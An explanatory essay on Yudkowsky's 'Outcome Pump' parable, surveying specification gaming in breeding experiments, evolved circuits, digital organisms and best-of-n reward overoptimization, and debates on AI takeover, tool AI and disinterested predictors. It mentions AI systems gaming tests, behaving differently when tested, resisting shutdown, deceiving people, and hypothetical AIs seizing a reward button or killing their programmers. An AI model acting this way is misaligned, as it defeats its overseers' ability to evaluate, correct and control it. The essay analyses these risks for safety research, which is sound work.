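If the beetles in the small populations laid fewer eggs, part of the response slightly resembled the reduced breeding that the earlier biologists had expected. The response also included cannibalism, which they had not expected. Yudkowsky's version, in which the insects ate one another's young instead of breeding less, simplifies a result that had four causes.

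Restraint was a possible outcome. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* gives the condition for it to spread as C/B < F_ST, where C is what an animal loses by holding back, B is what its neighbours gain, and F_ST measures how closely related neighbours are. Yudkowsky cites a simulation in which restraint reduces an animal's reproductive success by 3% and a wholly restrained group does twice as well as a wholly selfish one. Both types survive when each group has 25 animals, but only the selfish type survives when each has 50. Cannibalism can spread without meeting this condition because it benefits the cannibal directly. As with the invented fire, several routes passed the test in the beetles' case, and the ones that selection could reach most easily contributed most.

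The beetle experiment differs from the fire because Wade got what he wanted. He selected for small populations and got them. Nobody in the laboratory had hoped that the beetles would restrain their breeding; that expectation came from a theory about wild animals. The experiment is good evidence that selection can pass a test in ways the test's supporters never thought of, but weaker evidence that it defeats the purpose of the person who sets it up.

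### Hens selected for eggs

Hen breeding is a better example of selection defeating its purpose. William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, wanted more eggs from hens that shared cages. In Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson says that breeding from the best layer in each cage made egg production fall. The best layers laid more partly by suppressing the hens around them, and after six generations the birds were plucking and killing one another. When Muir instead bred from all the hens in the most productive cages, production rose 160% in six generations.

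Like distance from the burning building in the thought experiment, a hen's own egg count is easy to measure but incomplete. It leaves out how she affects other hens, and breeding from the hens with the highest counts favours hens that harm their neighbours.

Wilson has long advocated group selection, and his account is vivid enough to need checking. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* supports his general point more cautiously, stating that the most productive hens in a coop are also the nastiest, so breeding from them *can* lower total production. A scholarly review, *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, describes the successful trial. Muir housed families of hens in nine-bird cages, kept or rejected whole families based on their group's performance, and compared them with an unselected line in single cages. Deaths among the selected hens fell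 from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as among the hens housed alone. The review's description of this trial doesn't mention a parallel line bred from the best individual layers, so Wilson's contrast between the two methods may not come from a single experiment.

The mortality figures also suggest that many of the extra eggs came from more hens surviving, as survival rose from 32% to 91.2%. Testing whole cages served both farmers' usual aim and the hens' welfare, although it measured welfare only through its effect on the results.

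Muir told Prosocial World (2016) that he had expected the outcome, because during his doctoral research he had selected flour beetles for surviving on very little food, and they had come to do so at the expense of others. Yudkowsky is probably right that most people don't think of such solutions unprompted, but someone who has seen selection produce one can learn to look for them.

Other experiments went as their designers hoped. Wilson and his student William Swenson blended soil into a slurry, added six grams to each of many pots of sterilised soil, and grew the same kind of small plant in every pot. They then started the next round with soil from under the largest plants in one treatment and the smallest in the other. Over several rounds the two sets of soils diverged, each producing plants of the size selected for. This worked without the plants evolving or anyone knowing which microbes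 were responsible. Prosocial World's account also cites a review by Charles Goodnight and Lori Stevens, which found that selection between groups had an effect in every laboratory experiment on it. This is strong evidence that such selection can change the chosen trait, but it leaves open what else changed.

In all of these experiments, a person chose the test. Bashey and Lively (2009) note that the experimenter in artificial group selection strictly defines what counts as a successful group. The user of an Outcome Pump likewise defines what counts as a successful future.

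### Evolved circuits

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to design an electronic circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. He used a chip whose internal connections are set by a string of bits. He began with 50 random strings, each configuring 100 of the chip's cells. A computer loaded each string onto the chip, fed it tones of 1 and 10 kilohertz, and scored how clearly the output distinguished them. The higher-scoring strings contributed most to the next generation, which the computer produced by exchanging bits between strings and mutating them.

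After several thousand generations, the circuit separated the tones almost perfectly, even though it had no clock, the regular pulse that keeps the parts of a digital circuit in step. Thompson then held the cells constant one at a time to find which ones mattered. Some had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. The design apparently relied on subtler physical effects within the chip. It also performed worse on a different part of the same chip, or at temperatures well outside the range in which it had evolved.

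The test required a circuit that worked on one particular chip in one laboratory. An engineer would normally want a circuit that works on any chip of the same model, in a warm room or a cold one. Thompson didn't score for that, so a circuit that depended on one chip's quirks could score as well as one that didn't.

Thompson had removed the clock and the usual design rules on purpose, to see what evolution could do with the physics of the chip, so the result was less of a shock than popular accounts tend to suggest. He got a working circuit that used remarkably few parts. In later work, he and Paul Layzell added the missing requirement by testing candidates on several chips under different conditions, and the resulting circuits tolerated such changes much better.

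In work published in 2002, Layzell and Jon Bird tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly varying signal. Their equipment joined transistors through a grid of switches, and evolution determined which switches were closed. Some of the successful circuits used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up radio waves from nearby computers, which they amplified instead of generating a signal themselves.

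The instruments measured a real oscillation. The experimenters wanted the circuit itself to produce it, but they tested only the output. Nothing in the process represented radio, aerials or the computers on the next desk, just as nothing in the Outcome Pump represents a gas main. Objects that happened to be in the room became part of the solution because they were there during the tests.

Thompson's evolutionary search used 50 strings over roughly 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 tests. An Outcome Pump with a breakdown rate of one in a million could run that many times fairly safely, but it couldn't reach these circuits the way evolution did, because it would have to try a fresh random string each time. A string for 100 cells has 1,800 bits, and if even 40 of those had to take particular values, a random string would succeed only about once in a trillion tries.

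### Programs that passed the test

Evolution in computers has produced many more examples. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolving programs subverted their intentions or exposed bugs the researchers didn't know about.

In one of the best-known cases, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks in the 1990s. He wanted them to walk or crawl, so he selected for speed. Some evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, which gave them a high speed while they fell. Sims removed this advantage by letting each creature settle on the ground before measuring its speed. Unlike the user at the fire, he could look at a bad result, change the test and run it again.

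Westley Weimer, Stephanie Forrest and their colleagues evolved repairs for faulty software. One of the faulty programs was meant to sort lists, and the test checked whether the items in its output were in order. Evolution produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the test because an empty list has no items out of order.

Charles Ofria's case most resembles deliberate deception. He was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and he wanted to prevent mutations that made them copy themselves faster. His software measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted any that were too fast, but the rates rose anyway. The test environment supplied different inputs from the main one, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

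The organisms didn't need to know they were in a test to look as if they were playing dead. A mutation that happened to slow copying under the test's inputs protected its carriers from deletion, and their descendants filled the population. For the same reason, the Regret Button favours futures in which the user can't press it.

These cases show that selection without a mind can produce unintended results, but not how often it does. Researchers told these stories because the results were surprising. The collection doesn't count ordinary successes, such as a simulated creature learning to walk as intended, so it can't be used to calculate a rate.

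In an experiment from the same field, Goldsby and colleagues got the result they selected for. They used Avida, a system of digital organisms like Ofria's (Ofria is a co-author). Each Avida world had 400 groups, and organisms ran faster if they performed one of five logical tasks. The hardest task quadrupled an organism's speed and the two easiest doubled it, which favoured individuals that specialised in the same few tasks. The researchers wanted groups whose members performed all five between them. At regular intervals they drew five groups at random, copied the one with the greatest variety of tasks, and repeated this 400 times to make the next generation.

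| Selection applied | Average number of different tasks per group, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Between groups and within them | 4.51 |
| Between groups only | 4.46 |
| Within groups only | 0.77 |
| Neither | 0.89 |

The averages come from 30 repetitions of each treatment. Selection between groups produced almost exactly what the researchers had asked for, even though some tasks earned organisms larger rewards than others. When the researchers made every task disadvantageous to the organism that performed it, the average fell only to 3.66.

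The experiment succeeded, but it also produced a mild, harmless version of Ofria's problem, because the evolved groups fitted the test more closely than its purpose required. The organisms evolved to time their work to the interval between competitions, and did worse when the researchers moved them to a world with a longer or shorter interval.

### Keeping the best of many answers

Best-of-*n* sampling is simpler than any of these and closer to the Outcome Pump, because changes don't build up over repeated rounds of selection. A language model writes *n* answers to the same question. A second program, usually called a reward model, scores each answer on how much people would like it. The user sees the highest-scoring answer, and the rest go unused.

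The selection step compares *n* scores and keeps the answer with the highest one. It doesn't write or revise answers, or predict which will score well. The model that writes the answers may plan, as a firefighter does, and the reward model has learned something about human tastes. But raising *n* from 10 to 10,000 only applies the same test to more answers, without making either model more capable.

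The method differs from the device in three ways. It always stops after *n* answers, so it never breaks down waiting for a good one. It keeps the best answer even if all of them are bad. And the user sets the strength of selection in advance by choosing *n*. Taking the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to about 10 bits of selection, and the best of 60,000 to about 16.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as *n* grows. Asking people to judge so many answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and defined its scores, which they called "gold" scores, as the true quality of the answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), to imitate the large model's choices between pairs of answers. In each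 best-of-*n* selection, a small model picked the answer and the large model scored it.

At first both scores rose together. With more answers to choose from, the small model's score for the winner kept going up while the gold score levelled off and then fell. The researchers found that the gold score followed a simple curve:

gain in gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

Here *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*) measures how far selection has shifted the answers from what the language model would ordinarily write. The constant α sets how fast the score climbs at first, and β sets how strongly it bends back down. They worked out this formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions agreed with the results of a new test with up to 60,000.

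The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Because *d* grows very slowly with *n*, the fall takes far more answers than the rise. If the score peaked at about 150 answers, it would return to its starting value at about 24 million, according to the formula. A user who generated ten times as many answers as the peak required would still be much better off than one who took the first answer.

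Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any that the small model had learned from. If longer answers were usually better in its training examples, it might learn to reward length, and heavy selection would then turn up answers so long that the rule no longer holds. Distance stopped being a sign of safety at the fire in the same way. Random error in the small model can't explain the fall. Suppose its score is the true quality of an answer plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution with the same variance. Half of every apparent gain from selecting high scores is then real, so the user gets less than the score indicates, but true quality never goes down.

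The study used language models from the GPT-3 family, which are now very old, and its gold score was itself produced by a model. Any gap between that score and what people want would add to the gap the study measured.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains why some users of the method meet this decline and others don't, for questions whose answers are definitely right or wrong. As *n* grows, the selected answer comes from higher in the range of scores, so the outcome depends on whether right or wrong answers are more common among the highest scores. Wrong answers can be more common there even if right answers score higher on average, because the scores of wrong answers may be more spread out.

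An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose half of a model's answers are right. The scores of right answers are normally distributed with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of wrong answers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Score above | Share of all answers | Share of those that are right |
|---|---|---|
| (any score) | all | 50% |
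| 1 | 1 in 2.7 | 66% |
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 64% |
| 3 | 1 in 44 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 in 390 | 26% |
| 5 | 1 in 4,300 | 7% |

Choosing among a handful of answers helps, but choosing among thousands is much worse than taking one at random, even though the scoring is just as accurate and right answers are just as common. If the wrong answers' scores had the narrower spread, right answers would fill the top of the range and more selection would keep helping. The paper distinguishes four patterns, including these two, and its experiments support the classification. The result of best-of-n sampling therefore depends on the upper tails of the scores for right and wrong answers, not on a general tendency to go wrong. A user can't see those tails by checking how the scoring does on typical answers.

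With a better test, selection can go further before it stops improving the results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons between answers, with 8,192 answers to each question. For each reward model, the paper recorded the highest average gold score that selection could reach before further selection stopped helping. This peak rose very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Using 500 times as many comparisons raised that square root only from about 2.5 to 3.6. The gold scores also departed from a normal distribution, particularly in the tails, so calculations like the one in the table are only a rough guide to real answers.

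The same paper also tested exponential tilting, a selection method that is nearly the Outcome Pump's rule. It multiplies each answer's natural probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, like the steepest future function in the invented fire. The peaks followed the same slow law as under best-of-n. With either method, someone who wants to select harder without losing what they were selecting for needs much more evidence about what people prefer.

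## What does the device show about artificial intelligence?

Yudkowsky added his note to the wishes post in May 2024 to answer people who cited the burning building as evidence that he and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group he co-founded, had expected advanced AI to have great difficulty understanding human values. He calls this a misrepresentation. He points out that the example "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all", and says that a post about what AIs can't do would have had an AI in it.

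Yudkowsky's claim is about an AI's preferences rather than its understanding. He thinks a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could predict human judgements without sharing them, just as a con artist may know what a pensioner values better than her family does and still care only about her savings. The length of a full description of those judgements matters to him because somebody would have to get that much information into the AI's preferences.

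The Outcome Pump illustrates only part of this. Its future function is the closest thing it has to preferences, and it has no understanding to compare them with. In the comments, Yudkowsky stated the lesson more modestly, saying that people can't say what they want by putting "crisp physical predicates" on reality. "More than 30 metres from the centre of the building" is one such predicate. The lesson is true of any machine that takes such predicates, but it applies to an AI only if people give it its goals that way.

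### A time machine that makes paperclips

Yudkowsky has also used a mindless machine to make a different point, that a strong enough search for outcomes is dangerous whatever carries it out. It comes up in a long online conversation that Ngo and Yudkowsky held in 2021 about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. (Richard Ngo is an AI safety researcher.)

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the paperclip maximiser, a stock example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky said he used to tell people to picture it as a mindless, malfunctioning time machine whose outputs lead to more paperclips. He said that if building nanomachines that kill the programmers would produce more paperclips, that is a fact about reality, not about paperclip maximisers. Ngo said this was very similar to the Outcome Pump, and Yudkowsky agreed.

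Yudkowsky also revealed more of his unfinished time-travel story than he had in 2008. In it, the people who built the time machine die because they would not otherwise have let the traveller go back or kept the loop open for so long. The beam hits the user at the fire for much the same reason.

Yudkowsky doesn't think an AI could do everything the time machine could. The time machine could produce a winning ticket in a truly random lottery, while a superintelligence would have to rig the draw. He used the comparison because people tend to imagine a superintelligence overlooking things they can see themselves. If we can think of a way to get a million paperclips, a much better planner should get at least a million, by that route or another. He hoped people would find this easier to accept about a time machine, but he told Ngo that it hadn't worked.

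The comparison shows that some ways of reaching a goal are harmful no matter who or what finds them, but it doesn't show how likely a given search is to choose one. How often each option comes up depends on physics for the Outcome Pump and on training for an AI. Suppose an AI proposes leasing a factory a million times as often as it proposes anything lethal, and accepts the first plan expected to yield 10,000 paperclips. It will almost always lease the factory. As with the device, the danger grows when ordinary plans can't meet the target.

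Ngo asked why training should produce strong general searchers instead of other systems that score equally well. Yudkowsky answered that it depends on how hard the training optimises, and that many existing AIs were not superintelligences. But he expects hard problems to contain many smaller ones, and he thinks training will usually find one general way of solving them before it finds a separate trick for each. His analogy is that a system that has learned to drive red cars will be very close to being able to drive blue ones. He may be right, but the Outcome Pump does not support this claim, because the device never learns anything.

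### Advice instead of action

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in May 2012 that people could avoid much of the danger by building tools instead of agents. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. A far more capable program could do the same for other goals, showing the user the best action and leaving the decision to them. Karnofsky was criticising the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. His post links to Yudkowsky's, but the case for tools doesn't depend on the Outcome Pump.

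A tool that showed the user the explosion before making it final would have helped at the fire, because the user would have rejected that outcome and kept looking for help.

In 2021, Ngo described a similar idea to Yudkowsky, in which a system writes plans for people to look at but doesn't carry them out. Yudkowsky asked how the system would select the plans that people see. He said that if a superintelligence designs nanomachines, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether it sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person retypes them into an email. In his view, the danger comes from the work people want done, and a time machine with no thoughts could do the same work.

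Ngo then suggested a planner that only solves problems about hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky accepted that this made sense and would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He doubted that ordinary training would produce it, and pointed out that somebody could give it the real world as its hypothetical situation without changing the planner itself. Nate Soares, who was moderating, suggested that readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a difference but said that a single line of code could remove it.

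In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon (2022) recounts a conversation that reaches the same conclusion. A participant called John says the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, and that people mistakenly place it in the AI that makes the decisions. The problem therefore also arises for an oracle that only outputs plans.

Yudkowsky allowed for some safe outputs. A program that prints "go save the world" is harmless, because the advice took no work to find and following it is left entirely to the reader. He was much more hopeful about a system that only produces mathematical proofs for a computer to check, as long as nobody has to understand them. He said that if a proof of one particular theorem could save the world, he would immediately switch to working on that. Unlike the distance measurement at the fire, a proof checker tests for exactly what the user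 wants, which is a valid proof.

Most plans are harder to check than a route on a map and easier to check than a design for nanomachines. A driver can see that a route ends in a lake, but may not be able to tell what a strand of DNA will do. Karnofsky's proposal helps to the extent that users can recognise a bad plan by reading it, and the replies to his proposal are strongest for plans that users can't judge this way.

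### A language model that writes an agent

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) tells a story about a text-predicting model that seems as far from an agent as anyone could reasonably ask. It has no wants and no memory, and it can't think coherently for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought. Its user needs a lot of paperclips by tomorrow and asks for the best way to get them. The model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it writes a short program that does three things:

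1. It asks the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. For each idea, it asks the model for code that would carry the idea out.
3. It runs the code.

The program is a crude agent, though the model has no desire to become one. The model only had to recognise that such programs exist and that one might work. The program's command for calling the model is a guess, because the model has no information about how anyone is running it.

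In the story, the user reads the program and decides not to run it. If the user had run it, the code might have crashed or placed a pile of online orders. In the worst case, its parts would have begun to coordinate, rewritten the program and spread across the local computers, until the result killed everyone. According to the post, the danger comes from "optimality", which means being extremely good at finding what works, and agents are just the most accessible tool with that much reach.

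The post describes Yudkowsky's parable as "by and large this same intuition pump" but says the two differ. Yudkowsky was writing about a search over possible futures. In the post's story, search happens during the model's training, where it can't hurt anyone, and again if somebody runs the program. Between those two searches, the model just gives a very good answer.

The story also gives considerable support to the opposing view, that agency matters to the danger. The post admits that an agent set on having its code run would have been harder to refuse. In nearly all of its disasters, the harm comes through an agent, either the user's program or an AI that somebody else builds. One reader, commenting on *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth*, said that claims such as "agency is orthogonal to optimization power" are clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two terms. A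 wiki page called *Agents are dangerous* takes a middle position, saying that optimisation is potentially dangerous but agents are more likely to be, because only their model of the world limits what they can search for, and they can give themselves more power to optimise.

The Outcome Pump shows that, in principle, a device can have enormous selection strength without agency. But its strength comes from a time machine. An engineer without one would need another way to get the same results, and planning is the most obvious.

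### When the machine understands the request

If someone asks a chatbot how to get an elderly woman out of a burning building, it will probably recommend calling the fire brigade, even if they don't mention that she should survive. Chatbots run on language models, which learn much of what people leave unsaid by training on enormous amounts of human writing. Like a firefighter, and unlike the Outcome Pump, a language model can therefore distinguish a rescue from a death that fits the wording of the request equally well.

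A reader of the 2024 note developed this into an objection to the idea of complexity itself, arguing that the length of a description depends on what the listener already knows. A rescue takes a very long description in terms of positions and distances alone, but a very short one if the listener has learned from human writing. The same reader doubted there is a firm line between predicting and acting, since turning a model's text into actions takes only a little extra software.

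Matthew Barnett, who had criticised MIRI's position in 2023, replied to the note because he thought it might be aimed at him. He said his argument was about specifying human values, and that he had never accused MIRI of expecting machines to misunderstand them. Specifying them would mean having a function that takes a description of any state of the world and returns a number for how good it is, in a form that people can inspect and rely on. Barnett thought language models had brought such a function much closer than MIRI expected. Developers who had one would only need to make an AI care about the function's output, rather than about the whole of human morality.

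Yudkowsky answered that even a perfect function would leave the post's narrow point intact, because the AI's preferences would still need to contain just as much information. He thought such a function might simplify some approaches, but that they would still be too hard because nobody knows how to make an AI care about any chosen thing. He added that the function has to exist physically somewhere. If it consists of a person pressing a button, an AI that experiments will discover that drugging the person, or building a robot to seize the button, also gets the button pressed.

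Barnett was more optimistic about supervision. He argued that judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, and that people can use other, non-agentic programs to help them judge. He said he objected only to the broader conclusions people had drawn from the parable, not to the parable itself.

Another reader questioned how much the argument depends on human values being complex. If it takes *N* bits to specify human values, a random string of that length has a one in 2ᴺ chance of being right. Even 100 bits, the lowest figure in Yudkowsky's guess, would give odds of about one in 10³⁰, so a random guess would almost certainly be wrong even if human values were quite simple. The reader thought that people already have little trouble getting machines to compute very complicated functions, and that the main difficulty, if there is one, is making such a function serve as the AI's values.

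The Outcome Pump tests Barnett's claim better than it tests Yudkowsky's reply about caring, because the device applies any future function automatically and nobody has to make it care. Suppose the user replaces the distance measurement with a language model that judges whether the mother has been properly rescued. The model approves every real rescue but also mistakes one fatal fall in a million for a rescue. In the invented fire, where someone rescues her once in 100 runs and she falls once in 1,000, the wish works very well, since a real rescue is ten million times as likely as a mistaken approval. If nobody is coming and a rescue has a natural probability of one in a billion, a real rescue and a mistaken approval are equally likely.

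A better judge therefore makes a very large difference, and Barnett is right to count it as progress. But when good outcomes are rare enough, the device selects outcomes that the judge wrongly rates as good, as happened with the reward models in best-of-*n* sampling. Sensible answers to everyday requests are good evidence that a judge works when good outcomes are not that rare, but weak evidence that it works when they are.

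### Staying close to a base model

One way to avoid selecting mistakes is to limit how far training can move a model from what it would ordinarily write. Developers usually begin with a base model, which has learned to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many subtract a penalty from the score for drifting from the starting model. In May 2025 a LessWrong post asked how "load-bearing" this closeness to a known-good base model is in modern reinforcement learning.

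The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It compares the two models by dividing the new model's probability for each answer by the base model's, and it is the average logarithm of that ratio over the answers the new model gives. With base-two logarithms the unit is the bit, so an answer that has become eight times as likely counts as three bits in the average.

If training balanced score against drift perfectly, the result would be

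new probability ∝ base probability × e^(score ÷ β)

where β sets the weight of the penalty. This is exponential tilting, the near-equivalent of the Outcome Pump's rule, with the base model in the place of physics. A large β keeps the model close to its ordinary answers, and a small one lets the highest scores dominate.

A limit on KL divergence applies only to an average, so it can allow a rare outcome to become much more likely. If a disaster has a natural probability of one in a billion, an Outcome Pump that needs 1,024 runs on average, which corresponds to ten bits, can raise that probability to at most about one in a million. A model that has drifted by ten bits could produce the disaster about 37% of the time, if all of the drift went toward that one kind of answer and the other answers kept their original proportions. Training won't necessarily do this, but the limit doesn't prevent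 it, and a scoring system that rated the disaster very highly would encourage it.

The drift also adds up over a long task. A tenth of a bit at each step comes to ten bits after 100 steps, although each step looks almost normal by itself. Staying close to the base model also helps only if that model's ordinary outputs are harmless across all the tasks people give it. The method is therefore most reassuring for short answers on familiar subjects, where people can check what the ordinary outputs are like.

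### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A more drastic approach is to stop selecting by outcomes altogether. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system that answers questions about the world and is trained without regard to the effects of its answers.

The paper traces the risk from current AI to "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified. A model that imitates human writing may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. Developers then reward it for how its answers affect human raters. The paper argues that the imitation and the rewards together create a selection pressure towards outputs that steer the world instead of honestly answering the question.

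Bengio and colleagues cite evidence of AI systems deceiving people, changing their behaviour when they detect a test, and resisting shutdown. Failures like these don't show whether selection is harmful by itself, because the systems can also plan. The failures could come from the training that selected the systems or from the systems' own planning.

Selecting programs for accuracy can favour one that steers outcomes, even if it has no goals and makes no plans. Suppose that 60% of struggling banks survive the month if a forecasting program predicts survival, but 95% fail if it predicts failure, because depositors panic. One simple program always predicts survival and another always predicts failure. If a developer publishes the forecasts and keeps the program that is right more often, the one that predicts failure wins by 95% to 60%, and many more banks fail. If the developer instead scores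 both on old records, from banks whose depositors never saw a forecast, the program that predicts failure is right only 40% of the time and loses.

The paper's central requirement, called consequence invariance, rules out the first kind of test. Training may depend only on a fixed set of data and the system's starting assumptions. The effects of publishing a prediction may never influence training or which version of the system the developers keep. Presumably, a company that retired every version its customers disliked would break the rule. The system, called the Predictor, can still forecast what would happen if somebody published its answer, but training never rewards it for making that happen. The Outcome Pump is the extreme opposite because it selects only by consequences.

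The data also need special preparation, because a Predictor trained on ordinary text might learn to repeat what people say. The designers would therefore record most sources as claims, in the form "this person said this on this date", and state as fact only things like direct measurements and proven results. The Predictor then has to estimate whether a claim is true, and can treat a threat or a boast as evidence about the person who made it.

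A guardrail checks each answer before release. The Predictor estimates how likely a specified harm is if the system gives the answer, and how likely it is if the system stays silent. If answering raises the probability of harm by more than a set amount, the system withholds the answer.

A Predictor is dangerous if its probability of causing a specified harm exceeds a threshold even behind the guardrail. The main theorem shows that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor if such Predictors are very rare among all those with a similar training error and training doesn't happen to concentrate on them. The paper argues for both assumptions but doesn't prove that a real system would satisfy them.

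Serious harm should be rare, the argument goes, because it would require many coordinated errors. If a disaster required the Predictor to underestimate danger on 40 separate questions, and each error had an independent one-in-ten chance, the probability of all 40 would be one in 10⁴⁰. But if a single flaw could cause all the errors at once, the probability might be nearer one in ten. Consequence invariance removes one likely cause of coordinated errors, which is rewarding the Predictor for their effects. The strength of the bound therefore depends on how good the argument is that no other cause would coordinate them.

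Bengio and colleagues also say that the theorem doesn't cover misuse, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It measures danger by the best estimate the available evidence supports, and that estimate may be wrong. The paper lists what preparing the data must achieve but doesn't give a finished method.

The guarantee also doesn't prevent anyone from using the Predictor inside an agent. Someone could write a program that generates a million plans for the fire, uses the Predictor to forecast how far each would move the mother from the building, and carries out the plan with the greatest distance. That program might well select the explosion. The Predictor would have forecast the distance accurately, and it would also have forecast her death if the program had been written to check for it.
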